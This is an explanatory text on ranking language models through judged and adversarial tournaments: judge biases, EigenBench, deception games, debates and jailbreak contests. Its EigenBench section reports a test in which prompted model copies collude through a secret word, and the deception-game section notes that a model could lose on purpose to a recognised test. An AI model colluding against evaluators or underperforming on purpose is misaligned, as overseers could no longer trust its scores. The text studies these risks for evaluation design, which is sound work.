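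Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 language-model judges on three sets of human preference data. They then took the five most order-sensitive judges and kept only 5% of the comparisons in which the answers had been swapped, so nearly all pairs appeared in only one order. The fit that ignored order predicted human choices much worse than before, while the fits with an order term for each judge stayed stable. The method assumes that a judge's bias is the same for every pair of models. In simulations where the bias varied between pairs, with a standard deviation of up to 1, the Kendall correlation with the true ranking fell from about 0.98 to 0.93.

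Interleaving is meant to reduce the bias in each verdict. In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 models as counsellors in conversations of 40–50 turns with simulated clients. They cut each conversation into stages and showed the judge, DeepSeek-R1, the first stage from A, the first from B, the second from B, the second from A, and so on. When the judge instead read one whole conversation after the other, the first won 56.8% of comparisons and the second 37.5%, an order term of roughly 0.4. With interleaving, the shares were 47.4% and 46.0%, an order term of about 0.03.

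Swapping positions gives each model an equal share of the favoured position, which is enough to keep the ranking fair. It does not change how often the first position wins, so Chen and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that swapping fails to remove the bias. Interleaving reduces the number of verdicts that depend on order. It works only on material that divides into matching stages, which rules out most single answers, and with an odd number of stages one model still goes first once more than the other.

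For a language-model judge, a sensible default is to show every pair in both orders, fit an order term for each judge, and report how often the two orders gave different verdicts. When human time is the main constraint, showing each pair once in random order and fitting an order term gives most of the benefit with half the reading.

### What balancing the order leaves untouched

Cancelling the effect of presentation order does not remove a judge's preference for style. In a test with five biased judges, Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that a majority vote over both orders recovered 61% of the five best answers, the same share as ignoring order did, and that the judges still preferred elaborate answers.

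Xu, Zeng and colleagues show that a style term added to the formula cannot be estimated like γ when each competitor has a fixed style. Suppose every answer from model X opens with an apology and no answer from model Y does. Raising X's strength by 0.3 and lowering the value of an apology by 0.3 leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so the matches cannot separate strength from style. In 48 pools of real verdicts, the data contained no information about the style term, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Software still returns an estimate if the analyst supplies a prior assumption about the term's size, but that assumption determines how much counts as quality and how much as style.

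The order term avoids this problem because the same answer can appear first in one match and second in another. Style also has to vary while the content stays the same, and the researchers could estimate the style term when they wrote the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's apology test is a small version of this design.

### One model, several models or people

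A single language model is the cheapest judge, and its results may be very stable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open-weight judges returned the same result in 97.3% and 92.3% of repeated evaluations. This consistency doesn't show that a judge is right, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

Judges often disagree about individual matches. Zarei and colleagues used four judges, and Cohen's kappa among them ranged from 0.29 to 0.52. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The judges still ranked the summarisers in broadly similar order, because many of the disagreements averaged out.

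A panel of judges therefore helps most with errors that its members don't share. Position bias is partly such an error, since its direction varies between models. A preference for elaboration is more widely shared. In the pools of Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 13 of the 15 judges favoured elaboration even though it was unrelated to quality. A panel of 13 such judges would make the same error and make the result look more certain.

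Most tournaments aim to match human judgment, but ranking models from human verdicts alone takes many comparisons. With 20 models from Chatbot Arena, Cai and colleagues needed 800 human comparisons before a Bradley–Terry fit to human data alone gave finite strengths in every random split. With fewer, some models had won or lost too consistently for the fit to give finite values. Their method first learns a common ranking from the panel of language models, then adjusts it using the human comparisons. The resulting rankings agreed well with held-out human rankings while using far fewer human comparisons.

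The panel's overall ranking can still be wrong for some users. On non-English prompts, a statistical test rejected the match between that ranking and human preferences in all 48 splits where the test was possible. After the researchers refitted the panel's ranking on those prompts alone, the test did not reject the match in any split. A developer who checks a panel only on English prompts would miss this mismatch.

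Humans also tend to agree less with a model judge when the match is close. Chen and colleagues had two experienced counsellors review 30 cases from their tournament. When a top-six model met a bottom-six model, kappa between the judge and the counsellors was 0.96–1.00. When both models were in the top six, it was 0.57–0.58, although kappa between the two counsellors was 0.85. The sample is small, but the results suggest spending human time on matches between the leading models, where the judge is weakest and their order matters most.

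### When the judge is also a contestant

Using the contestants as judges means the developer doesn't have to choose an outside judge, but a model may favour its own answers. Without an independent measure of quality, this bias is hard to quantify, because the model's answers may deserve their high scores (*Play Favorites*, 2025). *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore defines self-preference as the difference between the score a judge gives its own answer and the score reference judgements give that answer.

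*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a panel of outside judges as the reference. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken this bias. Showing the models' names reduced it by about 8%, although one would expect it to increase, so hiding the names offered little protection.

Familiarity may explain why judges still favour their own answers when names are hidden. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that judges favour text with low perplexity, which is text they find easy to predict. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model. Answers from closely related models may too, so the bias could extend to a whole family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) looked for family bias in models that judge descriptions of images, and found positive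 bias in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. That is weak evidence on its own, since 12 coin tosses give nine or more heads about 7% of the time.

Self-preference varies a great deal. In *UDA* (2025), it ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, so some models underrated themselves. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. A developer should therefore measure self-preference in each tournament. The simplest precaution is to keep models from judging their own matches and, if there are enough judges, the matches of closely related models.

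### EigenBench

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) makes every contestant a judge and gives more weight to the judges that score well. The method is meant for traits such as kindness, on which reasonable judges may differ, and it measures average behaviour, not rare catastrophic failures.

1. The developer writes a constitution, a list of criteria for the trait. The one for "universal kindness" has eight, including a preference for the response that embodies compassion, generosity and goodwill.
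2. Two models answer a scenario, such as a question from the forum r/AskReddit. They don't see the constitution.
3. A judge drawn from the same group of models writes a reflection on each answer, then compares the two on every criterion. It can declare a tie, and it doesn't know who wrote the answers.
4. The judge repeats the comparison in the other order. If it picks opposite winners, both results become ties. If it picks a winner once and a tie once, both results stand.
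5. A statistical model estimates how each judge rates each contestant.
6. A weighting rule called EigenTrust combines the judges' views into one score per model.

The reflections in step 3 are partly meant to reduce position bias. In a test with five small models, Claude 3 Haiku chose the second answer in both orders for 40% of pairs without the separate reflections and 26% with them. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first answer in both orders for 42% of pairs without them and 24% with them. Much position bias remained, so step 4 is necessary.

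The statistical model in step 5 is a Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. Each contestant j has a list of numbers vⱼ, its disposition, and each judge i has a list uᵢ, its lens, which determines how much weight the judge gives to each aspect of the trait. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up gives the log of the strength sᵢⱼ that judge i sees in model j. A further number λᵢ describes how readily the judge declares ties. The probability that judge i prefers j to k is then:

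sᵢⱼ / (sᵢⱼ + sᵢₖ + λᵢ√(sᵢⱼsᵢₖ))

The probability of a tie is the last term in the denominator divided by the whole denominator. Two judges with separate lenses can read the same constitution differently. When the researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku play 20 historical figures, the lenses for kindness spread along a line from secular figures, such as Richard Feynman, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis.

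The method uses these strengths to compute Tᵢⱼ, the probability that judge i would choose j's answer as the best of all the contestants' answers. Each judge's row adds up to 1. Suppose three models P, Q and R produce this trust matrix.

| Judge | Trust in P | Trust in Q | Trust in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| **Q** | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| **R** | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If all three judges count equally, the scores are the column averages: 0.367 for P, 0.400 for Q and 0.233 for R. Q wins. EigenTrust then uses these scores as the judges' weights and averages again. P's new score is 0.367 × 0.55 + 0.400 × 0.45 + 0.233 × 0.10, or 0.405, while Q's is 0.387 and R's is 0.208. P has overtaken Q, because R, the judge that thinks least of P, now counts for less. Repeating the step brings the scores to 0.422, 0.378 and 0.200, where they stop changing. At that point the scores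 t satisfy

t = tT

so each model's score is the average trust it receives, weighted by the scores of the judges. Chang and colleagues describe this as a rotating office: if each judge appointed as its successor the model that answered best, t would be the share of time each model spent as judge.

They convert each score *t* to an Elo rating using 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N*t*), where N is the number of models. In the example, P gets 1541, Q 1522 and R 1411. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model has ten times as much trust. This corresponds to match odds of ten to one only if all judges agree and never declare ties.

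The matrix includes each model's trust in itself. If the developer removes those entries and rescales each row to add up to 1, the scores become 0.354 for P, 0.422 for Q and 0.224 for R, and Q ranks first again. If all three judges had rated the contestants the same way, removing the self-trust entries would have narrowed the gaps without changing the order. Here P's lead depended on its trust in itself, so anyone using the method should compute the scores with and without these entries.

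### How well EigenBench's results hold up

In the main experiment, eight models judged each other in about 30,000 comparisons per constitution, drawn from 1,000 scenarios. The table gives the results for kindness, along with the models' average self-ratings on the same criteria, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Model | EigenBench score | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 7.00 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 7.00 |
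| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 6.13 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 6.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1489 | 6.50 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 7.00 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 6.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 6.50 |

Claude 4 Sonnet rated itself lowest but ranked third, while Grok 4 gave itself full marks and ranked sixth. Asking models about their own values is no substitute for having others judge their answers.

To compare these judges with people, Chang and colleagues collected about 3,000 comparisons from seven people, including some of the study's authors. They computed how each person and each model would distribute trust over the eight contestants, and measured the distances between these distributions. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. They conclude that the models approximate human judgements about as closely as people approximate each other's.

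The human figure is too low because the published formula also counts each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those seven zeros, the average distance between two different people is about 0.37, which makes the models look even closer to people than people are to each other. The models may capture a shared human view, but the result could also come from noise, since each person judged only about 50 scenarios. The seven people also differed widely, and a judge that trusted all eight contestants equally might have been about as close to them. The study doesn't report that comparison, so the result is weak support for using models in place of people.

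In a second check, fifteen models answered 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and judged each other's answers without seeing the correct ones. The resulting ranking put 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order by true accuracy. That is a Kendall correlation of about 0.77, which a random ranking would almost never reach.

The method succeeded mostly at separating strong models from weak ones. The four least accurate models finished in the right order, but among the eight most accurate, nine of 28 pairs were the wrong way round, a Kendall correlation of only 0.36. Kimi K2 was third in accuracy but finished eighth. The correlation among the top eight is more relevant to a safety tournament between leading models. The method may also suit science questions better than safety, because models that get a science question wrong tend to give different answers, while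 those that get it right agree. If the judges all share a wrong idea of what is harmless, their agreement will reinforce it.

### Do better-aligned models judge better?

EigenTrust's weighting assumes that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution is also better at judging whether other models' behaviour does. Chang and colleagues expect this to depend on the trait. They suggest that kind models are probably better judges of kindness, but plainspoken models may not be better judges of plain speaking.

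The GPQA check supports peer judging but is poor evidence for the premise. The weights ranged only from 4.8% to 7.6%, compared with 6.7% for each of the 15 models under an equal vote, so the ranking would probably have been much the same without weighting. In the kindness experiment, the scores in the table correspond to weights between about 9% and 17%, so the premise had somewhat more influence there.

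*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compares how 15 models rank as writers of answers with how they rank as judges. It proposes evaluating models by their judging, which makes sense only if the two abilities are correlated. Both rankings used GPT-4o as the reference, so a model that shares GPT-4o's preferences would do well on both. The study also concerns general response quality. Recognising the better answer to an ordinary request depends partly on competence, and a competent model can still be dishonest.

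That possibility matters more for safety than for kindness. A model could behave well in every scenario, earn a high weight and then use it to favour its allies. Chang and colleagues tested a simple version of this by instructing copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to include a secret word in their answers and to prefer answers containing it. The copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew from one to five, while the three honest contestants kept roughly the same scores relative to each other. The copies did not always favour their own side, but the researchers expect that, with a more forceful prompt, they would dominate the ranking once they were in the majority.

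A developer can test whether higher-scoring contestants are better judges by having people label a few hundred of the tournament's matches. If those contestants don't agree with the labels more often than the others do, there is no reason to give their judgments more weight. EigenBench also allows human judges to hold a fixed share of the weight regardless of how the models score, which limits how much a colluding group can gain.

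## Balancing sides and roles in adversarial matches

In the matches covered so far, both models do the same task and a judge compares the results. In an adversarial match, one model attacks and the other defends, or one lies and the rest try to work out who is lying. Swapping two answers changes only the order in which the judge reads them, but swapping an attacker with a defender gives each model a new task that needs different skills.

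### One strength per role

The Bradley–Terry model therefore needs two strengths per model. Let aᵢ be model i's strength as liar or attacker, and dⱼ model j's strength as detector or defender. Let ρ be the role's own advantage, which is what the rules give the liar's side whoever plays it. When i lies and j detects:

log-odds that i beats j = aᵢ − dⱼ + ρ

Like the order term for a judge, ρ distorts the ratings unless the schedule balances it. If ρ is 200 Elo points, a model that plays the liar in 70% of its games against an equally strong opponent is rated about 73 points higher than that opponent. Having each model play both roles equally often removes this gap.

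Balancing the roles also prevents apparent cycles. If i and j play each role equally often, i wins more than half of their games exactly when aᵢ + dᵢ is larger than aⱼ + dⱼ. Any advantage from the role itself cancels out, and ranking models by this sum can't produce a cycle. But models with different strengths can have the same sum, so a good liar that detects lies badly can tie with a poor liar that detects them well.

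Separate ratings for each role distinguish skill at lying from skill at detecting lies. The simplest way to get them is to enter each model as two competitors, such as "GPT-5 as wolf" and "GPT-5 as villager". The results can then rank the liars against each other and the detectors against each other. Without a reference point, they can't show whether a model lies better than it detects lies, because raising every liar's strength by 100 points and lowering the role advantage ρ by 100 changes no prediction.

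### Measuring a role's own advantage

Players that choose moves at random have no skill in either role, so any advantage one side has in a game between them comes from the rules. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) used random players to measure this advantage in six hidden-role games, in which some players secretly belong to an opposing side. Ten language models also played each other equally often on each side, with one model controlling every player on a team. The rules determined every result without a judge.

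In one of the games, Chameleon, every player except the Chameleon knows a secret word, and the Chameleon has to hide its ignorance. All ten models had a higher rating as the Chameleon than as the Citizens who hunt it. Random play already gives the Chameleon's side a 200-point Elo advantage, and subtracting it changes how the two roles compare for some models.

| Model | Chameleon rating minus Citizen rating | After subtracting random play's 200 |
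|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 540 | 340 |
| GPT-4o | 462 | 262 |
| GPT-5-mini | 214 | 14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52 | −148 |

GPT-5-mini appears much better at deceiving than at detecting deception before the correction, but about equally good at both after it. For Qwen3-1.7B, the correction reverses which role is stronger. Resistance, another of the games, is balanced under random play, so its gaps between roles come from the models. In that game, GPT-5-mini rated 220 points lower as a saboteur than as an honest team member, while Qwen2.5-3B rated 447 points higher as a saboteur. Across all games and models, the uncorrected gap between the two roles exceeded 100 points in 37 of 60 cases.

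A role's advantage depends on the exact rules of the game. When He and colleagues replayed the same deals of their Werewolf game without its discussion phase, the wolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%, a shift of about 130 Elo points. A developer who shortens a game to save money therefore has to measure the advantage again. The random player is also an imperfect zero point, because its results depend on how it chooses among legal moves and on the other players in the game.

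Playing a model against itself can't replace either the random player or the tournament. In self-play, the formula gives aᵢ − dᵢ + ρ, so a high win rate for the liar can mean that the model lies well, that it detects lies badly, or that lying is the easier role. As the wolves, GPT-5-mini won 89% of games against other models but only 37% against itself.

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) shows how easily self-play results can mislead. Three models each played ten games, and each game had ten copies of one model, three of them secretly traitors. GPT-4o's traitors survived 93% of the time, compared with 33% for DeepSeek-V3's and GPT-4o-mini's, but this may be because their opponents voted badly rather than because GPT-4o lies better. Only 10% of the votes by its loyal players named a traitor, while a random vote on the first day would have done so about 37% of the time. In the tournament run by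 He and colleagues, GPT-4o villagers cast 76% of their votes for a wolf, against a chance rate of 41%. The games differ, so the contrast doesn't settle how well GPT-4o detects lies, but it does show that the *Traitors* result applies to one game played among copies, not to the model in general.

Team games also need a rule for what counts as one match. He et al. enter one result for every pair of opposing players, so a Werewolf game with two wolves and four villagers counts as eight identical results and a Chameleon game as four. They compute confidence intervals by resampling these results as if they were separate matches, so the intervals for hidden-role games are probably too narrow, by a factor of up to √8 (about 2.8). Werewolf also gets twice the weight of Chameleon in the combined ratings. Counting each game as one match avoids both problems.

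### Two hidden-role tournaments

Foaster publishes a Werewolf benchmark with a separate Elo rating for each role. Two wolves, who know each other, try to get four villagers voted out or killed, while the villagers try to identify the wolves. One villager can check a player's identity each night, and another can save or kill one player. In the first round-robin, seven models played ten matches per pair, with the roles balanced. The ratings below come from the benchmark's model profiles, which also cover models added later, so they may draw on more games than the first round-robin.

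| Model | As wolf | As villager | Villager minus wolf | Compared with the average gap of 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | 1476 | −32 | −130 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1168 | 1091 | −77 | −175 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | 1360 | 197 | 99 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1107 | 1239 | 132 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1103 | 1273 | 170 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1077 | 1274 | 197 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 931 | 1030 | 99 | 1 |

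Kimi-K2 ranks second of the seven models as a wolf but sixth as a villager. GPT-5 ranks first in both roles. When GPT-5 played the wolves, the village voted out a villager on about 93% of first days and about 93% of second days. When the other models played the wolves, this happened less often on the second day than on the first.

Villager ratings average 98 points more than wolf ratings. Foaster gives no random-player result, so this gap may reflect only the rules. The last column subtracts the gap to show which role each model is better at, relative to the average entrant. GPT-5's two ratings are nearly equal, so it is stronger as a wolf relative to the field.

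The figures are also noisy. Ten matches per pair give each model 30 games in each role. For a model that wins about half of them, each rating has a 95% interval of roughly ±125 points, and the difference between the two ratings is uncertain by about 175 points. Only Kimi-K2's gap is at the edge of what chance could produce. The head-to-head grid has five games per cell, and a 4–1 result is compatible with a true win rate from 28% to 99%. Five games are too few to establish the "rock-paper-scissors" edge that Foaster sees in some of these cells.

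Carrot–Parsnip, a much simpler game that is cheaper to run, shows a clearer contrast between the roles. Five players talk for three rounds and then vote. One player, the Parsnip, is secretly the odd one out and wins by surviving the vote, while the four Carrots win by voting it out. Five models played a 250-game round-robin, with each model playing 50 games in each role, including games against itself.

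| Model | Wins as Parsnip (liar) | Wins as Carrots (detectors) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32 | 39 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38 | 16 | 54 |
| Ministral 8B | 32 | 13 | 45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31 | 13 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 25 | 11 | 36 |

The published results have the two role labels reversed, almost certainly by mistake. The accompanying text describes Grok as much better than the others at finding the liar but unremarkable as the liar. In a separate run of 250 games among copies of GPT-4o mini, the Carrots won 25%, which is consistent with 13 wins in 50 (26%) but not 31 (62%).

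With the labels corrected, Llama 4 Maverick was the most successful liar and came second overall, although 38 of its 54 wins came from deceiving the others. Claude Haiku 3 came last overall and won least often as the liar. The wrong labels make Grok look exceptional at deception, when its strength in this game was detecting it.

### Ability to lie and readiness to lie

Neither tournament measures whether a model is honest with users. A wolf has to lie to win, so its win rate shows how well a model deceives when its role requires it. A model that does this well may still be truthful with users. He et al. also had a language model grade every transcript for breaches of social rules, but hardly any model lost points because deception within a game did not count as a breach.

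A low rating as the liar is equally weak evidence of honesty. The model may have refused to lie, lied clumsily, or failed to follow the game. In He and colleagues' tournament, the game engine could not use 11.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's replies as written, compared with 0.6% of GPT-5-mini's, and the faulty replies counted as moves. A model could also lose on purpose if it recognised the game as a test of deception.

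An overall rating makes the problem worse by rewarding successful lies. Suppose models P and Q detect lies equally well, Q is 200 Elo points better as a liar, and the rules favour neither role. Against P, Q wins 76% of its games as the liar and 50% as the detector, which averages to 63% and a lead of about 92 points. The better liar would therefore come first in what the developer might call an honesty tournament, even with perfectly balanced roles.

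The two role ratings measure different aspects of safety. A developer worried about dangerous persuasive ability should use a model's rating as the liar, where higher is worse, while a developer whose assistant has to resist manipulation should use its rating as the detector. The sum of the two ratings isn't useful for either purpose.

Even a detector's rating needs a control, because when one model plays all the detectors and another plays the liar, the detectors may vote out whoever writes differently. A follow-up to the Carrot–Parsnip tournament tested this by seating one Claude Haiku 3 with four copies of Grok. Haiku was the liar in 50 games. Another 50 games had no liar, and the players knew only that the two versions were equally likely. The group eliminated Haiku in 23 of the games in which it was lying and 5 of the games in which it was not. Grok was somewhat suspicious of a player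 that wrote differently, but that can't explain most of its success at catching the liar.

What a model does during a game can also be more informative than whether it wins. He and colleagues counted how often models gave away a secret that their side needed to keep. Across the ten models, secret-keeping in two games correlated at 0.76 and 0.65 with scores on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of respect for private information, while the overall Elo rating correlated at only 0.28. A second privacy benchmark, ConfAIde, did not show this pattern at first. Its scoring counted any mention of the person whose secret was at stake as a leak. When the researchers scored only the reply meant for the other party, the correlations became positive (0.37 and 0.73). Ten models is a small sample, but these counts require no additional games.

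To measure readiness to lie, a match has to let the models choose whether to lie. Both models would get the same task, in which lying would help but nobody asks for it, and a model that lies would lose to one that doesn't. Because both models have the same role, the match needs no role term.

### Debate sides

Debates have their own role effect, since one side usually has the easier case. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025), eleven models debated 50 exam questions. The Pro side defended the official answer, while the Con side was told that this answer was wrong and argued for another. GPT-4o judged the debates without knowing the correct answer. Pro had the advantage of defending the official answer, and it also won any debate that had no clear winner after five rounds.

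Cao and Zhao had every pair of models debate every question twice, with the sides swapped, for a total of 5,500 debates. They found a few cycles when they looked at one role at a time, but only one marginal violation of transitivity when they combined both roles. They take this as evidence that swapping sides removes positional bias.

The formula above predicts much the same result. Suppose three models are equally good and Pro wins 70% of the time. In a table of Pro results alone, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 70 to 30. But B also beats A by the same margin when B is Pro, so the apparent cycle comes entirely from the advantage of playing Pro. Combining the results from both roles gives a 50% win rate for every pair. The combined table also has twice as many debates per pair, which removes some cycles that are due to chance. A search for cycles in an adversarial tournament should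 therefore start from role-balanced results.

Skill can outweigh a favourable role. Mistral 7B won only 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 even when defending the official answer. The top nine models ranked the same by wins as Pro as they did overall, so the choice of role hardly affected the order in this tournament.

That agreement would be less reassuring in a tournament meant to measure honesty, because in half the debates a model is rewarded for persuading the judge that a correct answer is wrong. These wins measure how well a model persuades a judge of something false. They don't prove dishonesty, since the Con side's instructions call the official answer incorrect and the model may believe them. A developer should report these wins separately from wins in defence of correct answers.

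### Attackers against defenders

Robustness tournaments usually produce a table with attacks in the rows and defended models in the columns. Each cell gives an attack success rate. Consider two attacks and two defences:

| | Against D1 | Against D2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack 1** | 60% | 20% |
| **Attack 2** | 10% | 50% |

Which defence is safer depends on how often each attack occurs. If attack 1 makes up a share *p* of the attempts, D1 fails in 10% + 50% × *p* of them and D2 in 50% − 30% × *p*. Their failure rates are equal only when *p* is one half.

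| What the attacker does | D1 fails | D2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both attacks equally often | 35% | 35% |
| Uses attack 1 three times out of four | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Uses attack 2 three times out of four | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Always uses the better attack for that defence | 60% | 50% |
| Tries both attacks and needs one success | 64% | 60% |

The last row assumes that the two attempts succeed or fail independently. If the attacker may try each attack three times, the figures become 95% and 94%, and the contest hardly separates the defences. The result therefore has to be reported with the number of attempts.

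A model with one rating per attack and one per defence can't reproduce this table. With both attacks equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit gives D1 and D2 the same rating and predicts that, against either defence, attack 1 succeeds 40% of the time and attack 2 succeeds 30% of the time. These predictions are wrong in every cell of the table. The formula has no term for how well an attack works against a particular defence, so it ranks the defences in the same order whichever attack they face.

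The mix often depends on who happens to enter. The 2017 NIPS competition on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, ran the submitted attacks against the submitted defences and scored both sides on their totals. Under such a rule, if three entrants submit close variants of attack 1 and one submits attack 2, the tie between D1 and D2 becomes a 20-point lead for D2, even though neither defence has changed.

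A developer who knows roughly which attacks real users attempt can weight the rows accordingly. If attackers can learn which attack works best, the highest rate in each column is the better guide, and D2 does better on that measure here. Some rules compute the weights from the table itself, such as Kaggle's equilibrium rating for Werewolf, which a later section covers. Publishing the whole table lets readers apply their own weights.

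### Many players and many prompts

Public attack contests can't fill such a table, because most players meet only some of the models. Arena's *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform* describes a rating rule for this situation. On its site, RedTeam Arena, players try to get a model to say a given forbidden word. The rule treats each round as a match between a player and a combination of model and prompt:

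log-odds that the player wins = player's skill + prompt's ease + model's ease

The main benefit is that a model isn't penalised for meeting strong players. Suppose players beat model M1 in 50% of rounds and M2 in 40%, using equally easy prompts, but M1's players all have a skill of 1.0 and M2's a skill of 0. M1's ease is then −1.0 and M2's is −0.41, so M1 is about 103 Elo points more resistant even though players beat it more often. A player with a skill of 0 would beat M1 only 27% of the time, compared with 40% for M2.

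This correction works only if enough players face several models. If one group of players attacks only M1 and another attacks only M2, we can't tell from the results whether the more successful group is more skilled or its model is weaker. The rule also assumes that no player or prompt is especially effective against one model, so it misses any such effect, as does the fit to the table of two attacks and two defences.

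Two details limit the Arena leaderboard's use as a safety ranking. First, the published definition records a forfeit by the player as a win for the player. This may be an error in the text, but if the software does the same, models lose points whenever a player gives up. Second, Arena describes easily persuaded models only as "more controllable", not as worse, so anyone who reads the leaderboard as a safety ranking is adding that judgement themselves.

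### Crediting the defence that did the work

Many deployed systems are protected by both the model's own training and a separate filter that screens its inputs or outputs. In a match between an attacker and a filter, refusals by the model behind the filter can therefore decide the result.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, built a platform on which an attacking system and a defending system compete over a target model. The target holds invented secrets, so the organisers can check whether a reported leak is real. The defence rate is the share of rounds in which the attacker obtained nothing. In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal filter had a defence rate of 1.000 although it had blocked nothing, because the target had refused all 30 attacks unaided.

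Shen and colleagues expose such cases by also reporting an attributed defence rate, which counts only the rounds in which the filter blocked or altered something. The minimal filter's rate was 0.000. When an attack is blocked, the platform records how the target would have answered, without delivering the answer, so that the organisers can tell whether the attack would have worked.

How the filters rank can depend on the choice of target. The table shows one attacker's success rates over 30 rounds. The GPT-4o column averages three runs per filter, and the attacker was at a different stage of development in those runs than in the other columns.

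| Filter | Target: GPT-4o | Target: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Target: Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage, large model | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Three-stage, small model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimal, large model | 4.4% | 0% | 63.3% |
| Minimal, small model | 13.3% | 0% | 70.0% |

With Ministral 3B as the target, the three-stage filters are clearly better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacker succeeded only once in 120 rounds, and that one success puts a three-stage filter last. The researchers worked out afterwards from request logs which model each target was, and the identification of Gemini rests on a single run. When a target refuses nearly everything, the filters have almost nothing to block, so a tournament between filters needs a target that often complies with attacks. A tournament between complete products should instead use each product's own model, since buyers get the model and filter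 together.

Results also varied more between repeated runs than expected for the number of rounds. The weakest filter faced GPT-4o in three runs, and the attacker succeeded in 20%, 0% and 20% of rounds. If each round independently had a 13.3% chance of success, the average of the three runs, a given run would contain no successes only about 1.4% of the time. Rounds within a run are not independent because the attacker adapts, so several short runs are more informative than one long one.

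A filter that blocks every message has an attributed rate of 1.000, even if the target would have refused the attacks anyway. It would also block every harmless request. A fairer measure is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the filter stops. If 10 in 100 attacks would succeed against the target alone and a filter stops 8 of those, the defence rate rises only from 90% to 98%, but the filter has removed 80% of the successful attacks. The organiser should report this share and the percentage of harmless requests that the filter blocks, measured on a separate set of ordinary prompts.

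## Choosing which models meet, and how many comparisons to make

The ranking of the filters above changed with the target they protected. In ordinary matches, a model's win rate similarly depends on which models it meets. The schedule determines those opponents and most of the cost.

### Four schedules and what they cost

Suppose a developer ranks 20 models on 805 prompts, as many as there are in the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval, and the judge reads each pair of answers in both orders. Comparing two models on all the prompts (one pairing) then takes 1,610 judge calls.

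With a fixed baseline, the developer picks one reference model, compares the other 19 with it, and ranks them by win rate. The reference model's own win rate is set at 50%. This takes 19 pairings, and each new model adds one more.

In a round-robin, every model meets every other model. Twenty models need 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairings, and a 21st model adds 20 more.

A Swiss-system tournament has a fixed number of rounds and eliminates no models. *Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024) traces the system to a chess tournament held in Zürich in 1895. The organiser pairs models for the first round at random or from an earlier ranking, then pairs those with similar records in later rounds, usually avoiding repeat pairings. With 20 models, each round has ten pairings, so five rounds have 50.

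In a knockout, the loser of each pairing drops out, so finding a champion among 20 models takes 19 pairings. Because 20 is not a power of two, 12 models skip the first round, which is called getting a bye. The other eight play for the four remaining places in the round of 16.

| Schedule | Pairings | Judge calls | Share of all pairs that meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 19 | 30,590 | 10% |
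| Knockout | 19 | 30,590 | 10% |
| Swiss, five rounds | 50 | 80,500 | 26% |
| Round-robin | 190 | 305,900 | 100% |

A knockout takes as many comparisons as testing every model against a fixed baseline, but it leaves most of the ranking undetermined. Even if the safer model always won, a random draw of 32 models would put the two safest in the same half of the bracket 48% of the time (15/31), and the second-safest would then be eliminated before the final. Organisers can prevent this by seeding the favourites into opposite halves, but only if they already have a good idea of the order.

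### The three-model example under each schedule

In the running example, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The table assumes enough prompts that chance doesn't affect the results. In a knockout, the model that wins on most of the prompts wins the pairing.

| Schedule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Baseline A | C (60%), A (50%), B (20%) |
| Baseline B | A (80%), B (50%), C (20%) |
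| Baseline C | B (80%), C (50%), A (40%) |
| Knockout, A has the bye | A wins |
| Knockout, B has the bye | B wins |
| Knockout, C has the bye | C wins |
| Balanced round-robin | A (60%), B (50%), C (40%) |

Each model comes first under one of the baselines. In the knockout, whichever model gets the bye wins. If A gets the bye, for instance, B eliminates C and then loses to A. A double knockout, in which a model leaves only after two defeats, has the same problem, because B would beat C again in the losers' bracket and then lose to A a second time.

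Devriesere and colleagues also describe a knockout in which competitors enter one at a time and each plays the current champion. A company uses this format if it replaces its reference model whenever a new release beats it on safety. In the example, the last model to enter always wins, so the order of release determines the champion.

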